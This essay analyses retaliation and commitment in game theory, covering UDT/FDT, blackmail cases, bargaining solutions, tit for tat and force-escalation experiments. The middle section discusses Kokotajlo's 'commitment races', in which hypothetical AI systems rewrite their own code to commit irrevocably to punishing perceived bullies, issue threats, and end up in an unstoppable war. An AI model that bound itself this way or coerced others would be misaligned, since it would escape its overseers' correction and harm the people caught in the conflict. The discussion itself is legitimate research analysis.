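"Never cheat, always punish" is a Nash equilibrium, because A would lose 5 by cheating and B cannot gain by choosing not to punish. "Always cheat, never punish" is also a Nash equilibrium, because B would lose 14 instead of 10 if she punished, and A would give up his gain of 10 if he stopped cheating. In the first equilibrium, punishment doesn't have to be certain. If B punishes with probability x, cheating brings A an average of 10 − 15x, so he stays honest as long as x is greater than 2/3.

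Only "always cheat, never punish" is subgame-perfect. Dai said that backward induction no longer seems reasonable under UDT, and that it was unclear what could replace it. UDT removes the conflict between what B wants earlier and later, but both equilibria remain, and UDT gives no general reason to expect the one B prefers. Dai thought a theory of logical uncertainty (uncertainty about the results of computations) was missing. With such a theory, each agent could work out how its own reasoning is correlated with the other's.

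The peaceful equilibrium is also the more fragile of the two in this table. While A stays honest, B gets the same payoff whether or not she is ready to punish, so she has no incentive to stay ready. In the other equilibrium, either player who departs from it loses immediately. B would have a reason to stay ready to punish if she expected some of her opponents to be opportunists who test her.

Being a good predictor can leave an agent worse off. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game that the researchers Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein discussed in 2015. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. A human who knows this can write down 9, because the agent will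 foresee the 9 and can then do no better than write down 1. To get the $9, the human only needs to know that the agent predicts well and responds sensibly.

In the cheating game, A is in the position of the human who writes down 9. B can avoid exploitation by refusing to respond sensibly to an opponent who has committed himself in advance, but B loses a lot with this policy if many opponents really can't change course. A later exchange on LessWrong illustrated this problem with a boulder. A driver swerves when a boulder rolls into the road, and nobody thinks she is giving in to the boulder. She would also swerve for an animal too stupid to model her thoughts. But if agents give way to things that can't respond to them, other agents gain by making themselves resemble boulders.

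If B follows MacIntosh's rule and spares locked-in opponents, she is 4 better off each time she meets one, but A can then get 10 by locking himself in. If she punishes them all, A gains nothing by locking himself in, which should deter him if he realises it in time. If he doesn't, or has already locked himself in, both follow their policies and end up at −5 and −14. Their commitments clash, and the total loss of 19 is the largest in the table.

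### Which side becomes rigid

Evolution offers one way of settling who gives way to whom, since it can make a disposition rigid without anyone choosing it. In *Evolution of flexibility and rigidity in retaliatory punishment*, Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) ask why natural selection leaves some social behaviour to flexible learning and makes other behaviour relatively rigid. They combine a model of evolution with a model of how individuals learn from reward, and find that this learning can be pivotal in determining where evolution ends up. An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman's *Flexible theft and resolute punishment* (2014), studied the evolution of reinforcement-learning agents, which come to repeat whatever has brought them reward. Its title describes the pattern, in which theft is flexible and punishment is resolute.

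The cheating game, played repeatedly by the same two players, shows how such a pattern could arise. Suppose A learns from experience and B punishes by reflex. Each time A cheats, he gains 10 and promptly loses 15, which gives him a reason to stop. If he takes five rounds to learn this, B loses 70 in those rounds and nothing afterwards. A lenient B would lose 10 in every round, so by the eighth round B has lost less in total by punishing.

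If B is instead the one who learns, and A cheats by reflex, B immediately loses 4 each time she punishes, sees no improvement, and learns to stop. Even if A would eventually have given up, she might stop too soon, because she would benefit only several rounds after the loss. A punisher who learns from immediate rewards therefore has a handicap that a thief does not, and selection could favour punishers who don't learn at all.

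This would fit with an evolved appetite for revenge, but it is weaker support for B in the original game. Here the reflex's benefits outweigh its losses over many rounds with the same thief, and even a CDT agent would have a reason to punish if she expected those rounds. UDT is supposed to give her a reason to punish in a game with only one round.

Selection can also make the thief, rather than the victim, the rigid one. Some birds, called brood parasites, lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. In 1979 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the mafia hypothesis, which holds that these parasites retaliate against hosts that throw the eggs out. Critics objected that retaliation takes effort and can do nothing for a chick that the host has already ejected. The parasite therefore faces the shopkeeper's problem, although it is in the thief's position. *Plastic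 behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* addresses this objection with a model in which retaliation emerges when hosts can adjust their behaviour, because the parasite's future chicks benefit from hosts that have learned to give in. In the model, being adjustable benefits hosts only once many parasites retaliate.

So a rigid policy of retaliation can protect an exploiter as well as a victim. In both models, the policy works because the other side is flexible enough to respond to it. If both sides became rigid, neither would benefit from its rigidity.

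### If A can avenge the punishment

The two-move game ends with B's punishment, which is convenient for B. Suppose there is a third move, in which A may take revenge at some cost to himself. Let r be the harm that his revenge does to her, and v the chance that someone she punishes will take it. The condition for committing becomes

p0 × L > p1 × (L + c + v × r).

With strong deterrence, punishing can be better for B than leniency even if everyone she punishes hits back. If r is 20, her expected loss in that case is 0.1 × 34, or 3.4, compared with 6 if she is lenient. If p1 is 0.3, however, punishing is better only when v × r is less than 6. With r at 20, that means fewer than 30% of the people she punishes can be avengers.

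B also has to estimate v among the people who would cheat her even knowing that she punishes. Suppose that 60 people in 100 would cheat a lenient B. Fifty of them back off when they learn that she punishes, but the other ten cheat anyway because they intend to avenge any punishment. Suppose also that she loses 50 each time someone takes revenge. If she assumes that only 10 in 60 of the cheats she punishes will be avengers, she expects to lose about 2.2 and commits to punishing. But all the cheats she actually has to punish are avengers, so her true expected loss is 6.4 and she should have been lenient. The more ordinary people her threat deters, the larger the share of avengers may be among the remaining cheats.

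B cannot rely on backward induction to rule out revenge by A. A classical A would not take revenge, because the punishment is over and revenge would leave him worse off. But by the same reasoning, a classical B would not punish him in the first place. If B departs from classical reasoning at the second move but expects A to follow it at the third, she is assuming that only she can follow a theory like UDT.

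Suppose A also follows UDT. He would lose 15 if B punished him and another 5 if he then took revenge. He estimates that B will punish him with 90% probability if he is harmless and 30% if he is vengeful, so his expected loss is 13.5 if he is harmless and 6 if he is vengeful. He therefore commits to revenge for the same reason that B committed to punishment, which is to deter a loss. But his estimate of 30% assumes that she will adapt to his policy, while her estimate of p1 assumes that he will adapt to hers, and these assumptions can't both be right. Under UDT, each of them chooses the policy that is best by their starting beliefs, but UDT doesn't determine what they should believe about which of them will adapt.

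If B treats A's revenge as a new wrong and punishes that as well, the costs can grow quickly. Say that each punishment costs her c and that each one provokes revenge with chance v. Her expected cost X from the moment she starts punishing satisfies X = c + v × (r + X), because after each act of revenge she is back where she began. This gives

X = (c + v × r) / (1 − v).

With c at 4, r at 20 and v at one half, X is 28. Including the original loss of 10, she loses 38 on average when he cheats despite her deterrent, so the policy is worthwhile only if p1 is below about 0.16. If she punished the cheating once and left any revenge unanswered, she would lose 24 on average, and the policy would be worthwhile up to a p1 of 0.25. As v approaches 1, her expected loss from always retaliating grows without limit, at least on paper.

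A UDT agent can write a stopping point into its policy from the start, and these figures are a reason to do so. But if A knows when B will stop, A has less to fear from taking revenge. How much restraint B should build in therefore depends on whether her willingness to keep punishing lowers v. It may deter someone who takes revenge out of calculation, but probably not someone who believes the punishment was itself a crime.

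A third move also changes the outcome in evolutionary models. Wolff's *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation* models a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by free-riding on the others, and lets retaliation against punishers evolve. When mutations keep introducing new behaviour, punishment can still raise cooperation but cannot stabilise full cooperation. Experiments usually give a more favourable result for punishment, but the review *Punishment* notes that most of those that linked punishment to more cooperation gave the targets no way to retaliate.

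### Schwarz's objection and the commitment reading

Even where the inequality favours punishing, B loses 4 and gains nothing by punishing A once A has cheated her. Schwarz thinks no argument about policies can make such a choice rational. His example is blackmail. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it came out, and he can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim is certain that he will never face this choice again. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

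Schwarz admits that this is a clash of judgments that neither side can settle from neutral premises, so he also examines the claim that FDT agents do better. In the victim's actual situation, a CDT agent pays $1 and an FDT agent is ruined. FDT looks better only if the comparison includes the blackmail that never happens. Schwarz accepts that as a fair way to compare designs for an agent, but notes that which design does better then depends on the environment. If somebody set out to punish people for following FDT, an engineer would be wise not to build an agent that followed it. The third move in the cheating game is a milder case of this, since an A who singles out punishers for revenge can make punishing the worse design.

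In another of his cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows it would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having them. The man counts his own existence as a benefit of his choice, although it depended on a decision his father made a generation earlier. An FDT agent deciding whether to punish would similarly have to consider everyone whose choice is produced by the same decision function. FDT might recommend punishing even if that were a poor policy for the agent itself, because of what it would imply about the others' choices.

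Schwarz prefers to change what the agent wants. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather bring the blackmailer down with him than pay, and a vengeful CDT agent rarely faces blackmail at all. This resembles MacIntosh's solution to the nuclear case, though Schwarz has in mind changes that evolution or an engineer might make, while MacIntosh has in mind changes that leaders should make to themselves. The drawback in the cheating game is that if B enjoys punishing enough to outweigh the 4 she loses by it, she will punish every cheater she meets, even in a population that her threats hardly affect. A UDT agent with accurate beliefs would not punish there. The vengeful agent is easier to build, and others can more easily believe that it will retaliate, but it doesn't check whether its vengefulness does any good.

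Some defenders of FDT reply that the dispute is partly about what the theory is for. Nearly everyone, including followers of CDT, agrees that it would be good to bind oneself in advance to refuse the blackmailer. One could make a single general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. A person who keeps that commitment behaves like an FDT agent. On this reading, FDT is a theory of which commitments to make and keep, and its defenders needn't claim that refusing to pay is the rational act once the blackmailer has made his demand. Schwarz could accept that. In defending dispositions, Gauthier made the stronger claim that the act itself was rational.

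This reading makes the advice easier to understand but just as hard to follow. In an adapted version of a case by the philosopher Will MacAskill, a predictor has prepared two transparent boxes for the last person in the universe. Taking the right-hand box means spending hours cleaning up glitter. The left-hand box contains a bomb, which the predictor put there only because he expected this person to take the right-hand box. He makes such a mistake once in a trillion trillion times. The general commitment requires the person to take the left-hand box and burn to death, out of loyalty to an earlier self who accepted that tiny risk to avoid the glitter. It is an open question whether anybody could keep the commitment in such a case. If people can't, others have no reason to expect it of them, and the commitment loses some of its value as a deterrent.

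On this reading, whether to punish also depends on when the commitment began. Suppose A cheats B on Monday, and on Tuesday B reads about UDT and is persuaded. If she asks which policy would have been best by the beliefs she held on Sunday, she may conclude that she should punish him. But on Monday there was no commitment for A to detect. He may have correctly predicted that she would let it go, and nothing she adopts on Tuesday could have affected that prediction. A commitment made on Tuesday can deter people only from Tuesday onwards, so on this reading she has no reason to apply it to what A did on Monday.

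## Two agents committed to punishing bullies who disagree about what bullying is

Anyone who wants the protection of a commitment to punish therefore has a reason to make it early. In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes what could happen if two agents both did this. Two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then, as a defence, modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. Many years later they meet, learn about each other, and end up in an all-out war that neither can call off.

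### Why they commit so early

Kokotajlo writes about consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their acts and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless doing so would hurt their reputation too much. When two of them divide something, the one that commits first can demand nearly everything, and the other accepts the remainder because it is better than nothing. Both therefore hurry to commit first, which creates a commitment race.

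Which agent commits "first" depends on when the agents learn about each other, and clock time matters only indirectly. An agent that commits before finding out what the other has done can still hope that the other will adapt. If it learns before committing that the other can't back down, it has to adapt instead. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström 2019) repeats Schelling's example of two people haggling over a house by letter. Either can win by signing a final offer that becomes binding on signature, but neither knows when signing whether the other has already signed one. If the letters cross, there is no sale, even if some price would have suited both.

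Both AI systems would do better if they waited to learn more before committing. But each gains by committing a little earlier than the other, when it knows less. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players can let a pot of money grow by passing it back and forth, but each gains by grabbing it one turn before the other would.

Adopting UDT doesn't obviously help. *The Commitment Races problem* likens becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and an agent that becomes updateless after ten minutes of thought may be stuck with the policy that looked best at that point. Kokotajlo says he once resolved to be updateless himself and is now glad he couldn't bind himself to it.

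Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes agents to commit before they are clever enough, or at least clever in the right ways, to see the war coming and choose a better commitment. He is not much reassured that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. People find it hard to bind themselves for life, but an AI might do it by altering its code, and others might find its threats easier to believe. He doesn't claim that war is the default outcome, and he describes his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held. One commenter reported knowing of real groups, some of them familiar with this literature, that had permanently stopped cooperating with each other because they were following slightly different principles. The commenter gave no details, so the report is hard to assess.

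### Two fair ways to divide fifteen days

Kokotajlo suggests that the two systems might disagree about whether the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution is fair. He gives no figures, so suppose that X and Y can share a powerful computer for 15 days if they agree on how to divide the time, and otherwise both get nothing. Each day of use is worth 1, but Y has work for only 10 days. They can therefore agree on any payoffs x and y where x + y is at most 15 and y is at most 10.

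The Nash solution picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Here the product is x × (15 − x), which is largest when x is 7.5, so each side gets 7.5 days. The answer would be the same if Y could use all 15 days instead of at most 10. Supporters of the rule think this is right, since an option that nobody was going to choose shouldn't affect the result.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution starts from the most that each side could get, which is 15 days for X and 10 for Y. It then gives each side the same fraction of its maximum, using the largest fraction possible. Here that is 60 per cent, which uses up all the days by giving 9 to X and 6 to Y. By this standard the Nash solution is lopsided, because it gives Y three quarters of its maximum and X only half.

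Suppose X has committed itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and Y to the Nash rule. X asks for 9 days and Y asks for 7.5, for a total of 16.5. Granting either request in full would leave the other agent with 1.5 days less than it thinks it is owed. Each also knows that the other will punish a refusal, so each sees the other demanding more than its share and backing the demand with a threat, as a bully would.

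If they had adopted each other's rules, X would have asked for 7.5 days and Y for 6, leaving 1.5 days over. Disagreement about fairness leads to a fight only when each side's rule favours itself. If both positions are equally likely, agents that choose a rule before they know their position should therefore fight about half the time. They will fight more often if they choose whichever rule suits them.

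Now suppose that when the talks fail, each side's punishment lowers the other's payoff by 10. Both end up at −10 because of a disagreement over a day and a half. X would have been 17.5 better off accepting 7.5 days, and Y would have been 16 better off accepting 6.

It could still have been reasonable for both to commit. An X that gives in to threats might expect opponents to take 10 days and leave it 5. If it commits itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, it gets 9 unless its opponent has made an incompatible commitment, in which case it gets −10. If q is the chance of that, committing is better when

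9 × (1 − q) − 10 × q > 5,

which means that q must be below about 21%. Y has even more to fear from a bully, since X could use all 15 days, so Y should commit if q is below about 43%. If both put the chance at 10%, X expects 7.1 instead of 5 and Y expects 5.75 instead of 0. Neither has made a mistake in its arithmetic. They were unlucky to meet each other, or their guess of 10% was too low, and they could hardly have checked the guess without finding out what the other had done.

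### What each side was owed

Whether X is threatening Y, punishing it or defending itself depends on the baseline, the treatment that each side regards as its due.

| Baseline | Y asks for 7.5 | X asks for 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky (X 9, Y 6) | X loses 1.5 | X takes its due |
| Nash (7.5 each) | Y takes its due | Y loses 1.5 |
| No agreement (0 each) | X gains 7.5 | Y gains 6 |

Contributors to LessWrong ran into this problem when they tried to define blackmail. One proposed that you are being blackmailed if someone has harmed you relative to the default, you can now do something either better or worse for them, and in the short term you would prefer the option that is better for them. If X takes the default to be the 9 days it was due, Y's demand clearly meets this test, because it harms X, X can either accept or punish Y, and accepting would be better for X in the short term.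 But Y can apply the same test to X with a default of 7.5 days and reach the opposite conclusion just as clearly.

The definition therefore depends on what "default" means. Another participant pointed out that the default is a situation that didn't happen, and the definition doesn't say which of the many such situations matters, or why. One answer in the thread was to imagine the smallest change to the world that would have stopped the blackmailer from getting in touch. That works well enough when a stranger sends a blackmail letter, because without the letter the victim's secret would have been safe. It doesn't help with X and Y, because if they had never been in touch, they would have no agreement and no computer time, and by that baseline both demands are generous offers.

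Another suggestion was that calling an act a wrong is an attempt to set up an equilibrium in which people avoid that kind of act because you punish it. The attempt may fail if others find your category bizarre, or if they would rather lock you up than tolerate your punishments. On this view, X can't make Y's demand a wrong just by committing to punish it, because Y also has to recognise the category and adjust to it. According to a related comment, blackmail is a human invention with no fundamental role in decision theory, and what matters is whether a policy of refusing will lead others to treat you better.

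Parfit's 1984 distinction between threats and warnings doesn't depend on what anyone was owed. He called an announcement a warning if carrying it out would be worse only for the other person, and a threat if it would be worse for both. By that test, X and Y are both making threats if punishing leaves the punisher worse off. The test doesn't distinguish an extortionist from a victim who threatens to retaliate, and Parfit spoke of defensive threats.

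States have fought over the same kind of disagreement, as in the 1962 border war between China and India, which Baliga and Sjöström discuss. From 1958 both countries moved forces into remote and mostly empty mountains where they had never jointly defined the border. An outpost that was an ordinary defensive measure according to one country's map could be an invasion according to the other's. Neither country wanted a war, but once their forces were in place neither could back down.

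### Whether better reasoning would prevent the war

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that act like idiots when they meet an opponent who seems committed. In his view, a sensible agent wouldn't simply give in to an excessive demand. It might, for instance, refuse just often enough to make the demand unprofitable, so that opponents would gain nothing by committing first. He adds that he wouldn't go to war over such a demand or look for ways to threaten the other side in return.

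Kokotajlo agrees that agents like this would probably be safe. By his definition they aren't consequentialists, because they consider how a demand arose. He worries that developers will build an AI on textbook theories such as CDT, or that an AI will pick up similar ideas while still immature and join a race before it can correct itself.

Wei Dai disagrees with Yudkowsky more deeply. He said he had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that everyone else working on it seemed stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one particular game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that into even an informal decision theory. Dai thought it possible that the right answer was for everyone to try to win the race as cleverly as they could, perhaps with some trading along the way. He therefore called commitment races a fundamental challenge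 to decision theory, and warned against treating them as a problem that was solved in principle and only needed programming. Yudkowsky replied that there was indeed a structural issue he didn't know how to resolve, and that he had meant to describe what a solution would have to be like. They still differ over whether a solution of that kind is likely to exist.

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that UDT can't be counted on to provide a solution. His example is the game of chicken. A driver could wait to see what the other does and go straight only if the other swerves. This prevents a crash, but an opponent who knows the plan will go straight and win. The driver could instead commit to going straight whatever he sees, which works well against an opponent who swerves and very badly against one who has made the same commitment. An agent faces this choice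 with every piece of information about its opponent. Letting the information affect its actions can help it avoid disasters, but also gives the opponent a way to influence it.

An agent that follows UDT chooses according to its starting beliefs. If X and Y both begin by thinking that the chance of an incompatible commitment is 10%, both commit. If X had begun by thinking it was 30%, X would have stayed flexible and there would have been no war.

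Yudkowsky objected to the idea that updateless agents are afraid to learn things. As he understands the theory, an agent can learn whatever it likes, because it will respond to the information as its past self would have wanted. Soto accepted this and said he had exaggerated to illustrate. He meant that the agent must decide in advance whether to let its actions depend on what it learns, and that agents with different starting beliefs will decide differently. He compared this to different notions of fairness, so on his account two perfectly updateless agents can end up in the same position as X and Y.

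Greater intelligence may not resolve this conflict. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently smart agents to bargain in a way that gives neither side a reason to try to outsmart the other, but Soto asks why most of them would settle on the same way. Suppose Y finds out what X considers fair and punishes X in proportion to how far this is from what Y considers fair. X then has a reason to change its idea of fairness, but X was planning to use much the same method on Y.

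Soto also points out that some problems get harder as the agents get smarter. A superintelligent AI would easily beat a human at Go, but it would have as much trouble as ever beating a copy of itself. Smarter bargainers can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence alone will solve the problem, though it doesn't show which effect would be larger.

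In later comments Kokotajlo proposed some defences. An agent could have a firm rule against being exploited and a way of recognising exploitation, which it could refine by moral reasoning. It could put off thinking about hostile opponents until it had a better theory of how to bargain with them. It could also learn from the ideas of fairness that human cultures have developed for dealing with one another. He argued that if many agents had such defences, bullies would mostly waste their resources and get into fights, and others might gang up on them.

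Another commenter replied that the bullies could reason in the same way. They might decide that compromising to avoid conflict would weaken their bargaining position, and adopt a firm rule against being fair. Kokotajlo agreed that an agent with good defences could still be harmed. It would be safe from exploitation only in the sense that nobody would profit from harming it. X and Y are already in this position. X's rule classifies getting 7.5 days as exploitation, and Y's rule classifies getting 6 that way. Each rule prevents the outcome it classifies as exploitation, but both agents end up at −10.

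Kokotajlo is nevertheless fairly optimistic, although he calls the problem one of his top priorities. He notes that most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping isn't a major problem because governments suppress it. Dai was less hopeful, since people often give in to threats and an AI that learned from them might be no better at resisting. The kidnapping example also depends on a government strong enough to stop the kidnappers, and X and Y have no such government above them. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, instead looks for changes to bargaining that would benefit both sides even if they never agreed on what was fair.

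*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, gave the most confident answer. The post originally argued that an agent could take as long as it liked over its commitment, provided that it didn't simulate its opponent until it had finished. The post's author found a possibly fatal flaw within days. An agent might decide to give in to opponents who had bound themselves without foreseeing that it would do so. This exception would spare the agent some fights and wouldn't encourage anyone to exploit it, since by definition those opponents didn't know about it. But if agents make such exceptions, opponents who rush to bind themselves may win after all. The author still thought the proposal might keep a small disagreement from turning into a disaster.

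### How the clash could become a cycle

The war in Kokotajlo's example results from conflicting commitments. It doesn't require any misunderstanding, since the agents know each other's rules by the time they fight. The war may go on for years, but X fights because Y asked for 7.5 days, and X would fight even if Y never hit back.

If each side also considers it bullying to be punished for a demand it thinks is fair, the dispute becomes a cycle of revenge, like the shopkeeper's quarrel over unpaid wages. Y then punishes X for punishing it, and X punishes Y for that.

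The 2025 post deliberately includes this kind of counter-punishment. In its example, two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each will destroy anything above 49% that the other takes, then another 0.5% for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. At first they take 50% each, and each destroys 1% of the pie from the other's share, leaving both with 49%. Both are now 2% short, so each destroys another 1%, leaving 48%. The losses then halve each round, leaving 47.5%, then 47.25%, until both sides settle at 47%.

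The post gives a reason for punishing punishment. Suppose one side asks for 70%, hoping the other will ask for only 30%. If the other side wants 51% and merely destroys the excess, the greedy side still has 49%, as much as it could have got by asking for 49%. Without counter-punishment, it loses nothing by asking for 70%.

X and Y could use the same scheme. If each destroyed only the part of the other's share that it considered excessive, they would still clash, but they would be left with 7.5 and 6 days and waste only 1.5. If each also punished half of its own shortfall, each round of punishment would be smaller than the last, and they would end up with 6 and 4.5. If each punished its whole shortfall, both would lose another 1.5 days every round until neither had anything left. A cycle can therefore end on its own if each side repays sufficiently less than it suffered, but it needs an outside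 limit if they repay in full.

Even partial punishment wastes much of the pie when the initial disagreement is large. If both sides had asked for 60% under the post's rule, they would have finished with 20% each. The author thinks superintelligent agents would guess each other's commitments closely enough to avoid this, but Soto doubts they would.

Baliga and Sjöström's model of human conflicts over territory shows how incompatible commitments can arise without any rules about bullying. Two players each hold part of a disputed territory and decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to claim more. Neither can withdraw a claim. If only one makes a claim, the other can concede or fight. If both do, they fight, because their commitments are incompatible. Making a claim has drawbacks whose size only that player knows, and they may be smaller for a player who thinks the existing division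 is unjust and would enjoy correcting it. Two players with different baselines might therefore both be readier to make claims.

In this model, making conflict more harmful can make it more likely. Suppose the players are equally strong, hold half of the territory each, and value a share by its size. A player who fights has an even chance of winning everything, so if a fight does each player 0.1 worth of harm, fighting is worth 0.4 on average. The opponent can therefore claim 60% and expect the player to concede. If the harm is 0.3, fighting is worth only 0.2 and the opponent can claim 80%. Players can gain more from a claim when fights are more harmful, and sometimes both will make one and end up in conflict. X and Y chose heavy punishments to frighten off bullies, but those punishments could also lead each of them to claim more.

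However, Baliga and Sjöström find that conflict in the model can be unlikely even though the players can't take their claims back, because players who would lose a lot by making a claim don't make one. They contrast this with an earlier model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, in which nobody loses much by attempting a commitment. In that model, both players always attempt the largest commitment they can, and if such attempts nearly always succeed, the players almost never reach an agreement. An AI that could bind itself by editing a line of code would be closer to the second model.

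Baliga and Sjöström also extend their model over time. Today's outcome becomes tomorrow's status quo, and a player who has lost territory may try to take it back. If the loser still judges by the old baseline, it will think it is only recovering its property, while the winner will see a new attack. A cycle can therefore start from a dispute that one side appeared to have won outright. A farsighted player has to weigh what it can gain now against facing a more aggressive opponent later, and may do better to leave some of the territory alone.

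## One mistake between two players who repay in kind

X and Y fought because their rules had different standards of fairness. A single mistake can also lead two players to punish each other, even when they follow the same rule and both want to cooperate.

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. Carol and Dan each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. According to *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, these are the most common payoffs in the literature. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the repeated version, they play many rounds without knowing which will be the last, so each can reward or punish the other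 for earlier moves.

A player following tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. The rule became famous in the early 1980s, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) recounts, tit for tat won, and then won a second tournament whose entrants had all seen the results of the first. A player who follows it never defects first, answers every defection by defecting in the next round, and goes back to cooperating as soon as the other does. It is about as mild as a commitment to retaliate can be, but Axelrod's tournaments tested it only among programs that carried out their moves without error.

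### What one slip does

Suppose Dan means to cooperate in round 2 but defects by accident.

| Round | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates, 3 | cooperates, 3 |
| 2 | cooperates, 0 | defects by mistake, 5 |
| 3 | defects, 5 | cooperates, 0 |
| 4 | cooperates, 0 | defects, 5 |
| 5 | defects, 5 | cooperates, 0 |

In round 3 Carol copies Dan's slip, while Dan copies her earlier cooperation. In round 4 he copies her punishment and she copies his cooperation. They keep taking turns punishing each other until one of them makes another mistake, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

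This is a cycle of revenge, because every defection after the first is retaliation for the one before it. But it doesn't escalate. Tit for tat returns only one defection for each one received, and the victim loses the same 3 points each time.

Carol, who is in the shopkeeper's position, would usually have done better to let the slip pass. If the game continues after each round with probability p, retaliating brings her 5/(1 − p²) points on average from round 3 onwards, while letting it pass brings 3/(1 − p), which is more whenever p is above two thirds. This is why tit for tat is not, in general, subgame-perfect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

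Further mistakes move the pair between three patterns. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects by accident, both then copy a defection and get 1 point a round. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by accident, peace returns. Now suppose that every move has the same small chance of coming out the opposite way. To see what happens in the long run, trace one of Carol's moves backwards. It copies Dan's previous move, which copied Carol's move before that, and so on back to round 1, with a small chance of a flip at each step. Over enough steps the number of flips is as likely to be odd as even, so Carol cooperates half the time. Dan's move in the same round goes back through a separate series of moves with its own flips, so it is like the toss of a second coin. The pair therefore spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes, and each player averages

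(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

In the long run, two players who repay in kind do no better than two who choose at random. The error rate affects only how soon they fall to that level. If 1% of moves go wrong, each player has about a 75% chance of cooperating in round 35 and a 57% chance in round 100.

The result is worse if mistakes can only turn cooperation into defection. Herrera and Kydd (2023) concentrate on such mistakes in *Don’t Look Back in Anger*, and they consider them the more serious problem between states. Because nobody cooperates by accident, two players who use tit for tat cannot return to mutual cooperation after a mistake, and eventually both defect forever for 1 point each a round.

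### When the blows get bigger

In the prisoner's dilemma every defection is the same size, but real retaliation varies. As a simple illustration, suppose each side perceives an injury as m times its true size and repays r times what it perceives. A blow of size x then brings a reply of size rm × x, and the nth reply has size (rm)ⁿ × x. The blows shrink if rm is below 1, grow if it is above 1, and stay the same size if it is exactly 1, as in tit for tat.

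Suppose both sides feel injuries as 20% worse than they are, so m is 1.2, and each repays three quarters of what it feels, so rm is 0.9. A first blow of 10 brings replies of 9, 8.1 and 7.3, and the tenth reply is 3.5. The quarrel dies out, but the blows add up to 100 in the end, ten times the original injury. If each side instead repays everything it feels, rm is 1.2. The replies are 12, 14.4 and 17.3, and the tenth is 62, although both sides believe they are returning exactly what they got. Even if each repaid only 90% of what it felt, the blows would grow by 8% each time.

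One side can stop the growth by itself, because the blows shrink over a full exchange whenever the product of the two sides' values of rm is below 1. If Carol's rm is 1.2, Dan's has to be below about 0.83. With an m of 1.2, he would have to return less than about 69% of what he thinks he has suffered, which he would probably regard as letting her get away with it.

*Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) measured escalation between people who were trying to repay each other exactly. In each of six pairs, a motor started the exchange by pressing on one participant's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons. The two then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds, with instructions to apply the force they had just felt. Neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose in every pair, by an average of 38% a turn. After eight turns it had risen by 3.2 newtons,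 to almost 14 times its starting level.

In the model's terms, the instructions set r at 1 and the participants behaved as if m were 1.38. A follow-up with 12 people, tested one at a time, suggests why. A motor pressed on each person's left finger, and they tried to reproduce the force by pressing on that finger with their right hand. They consistently pressed too hard, but were much more accurate when they controlled the motor with a joystick instead. Shergill and colleagues think the brain predicts the sensation a movement will cause and subtracts part of it, so a force feels about half as strong to the person producing it. This doesn't work with a joystick because it is too unusual a way of pressing on one's own finger. So two children who each insist that the other hit harder may both be telling the truth about what they felt.

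More data support the perceptual effect than the escalation. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* models the effect using several sets of force-matching experiments, one of which had 121 participants, whereas the escalation result comes from six pairs. Pressing on a fingertip also differs greatly from a feud, in which people who have been insulted or robbed can't compare the injury with a sensation of their own.

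People who are free to choose their reply don't always escalate either. In *Both partners’ negative emotion drives aggression during couples’ conflict*, couples in a laboratory game chose the level of the blasts they gave each other. The researchers expected the levels to rise over the rounds but found no evidence that they did. The partners matched each other closely, with a correlation of 0.84 between their overall levels. *Men’s impulsivity underpins gender differences in aggressive behaviour* reports a slight wave in a similar game. One opponent escalates, the other eventually matches them, and then both ease off before the pattern starts again. These players seem to lower r when the blasts get strong, which the finger-pressers were told not to do. They also chose a level for each blast, so a weakened sense of their own force was less likely to mislead them.

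### Repairs and what they cost

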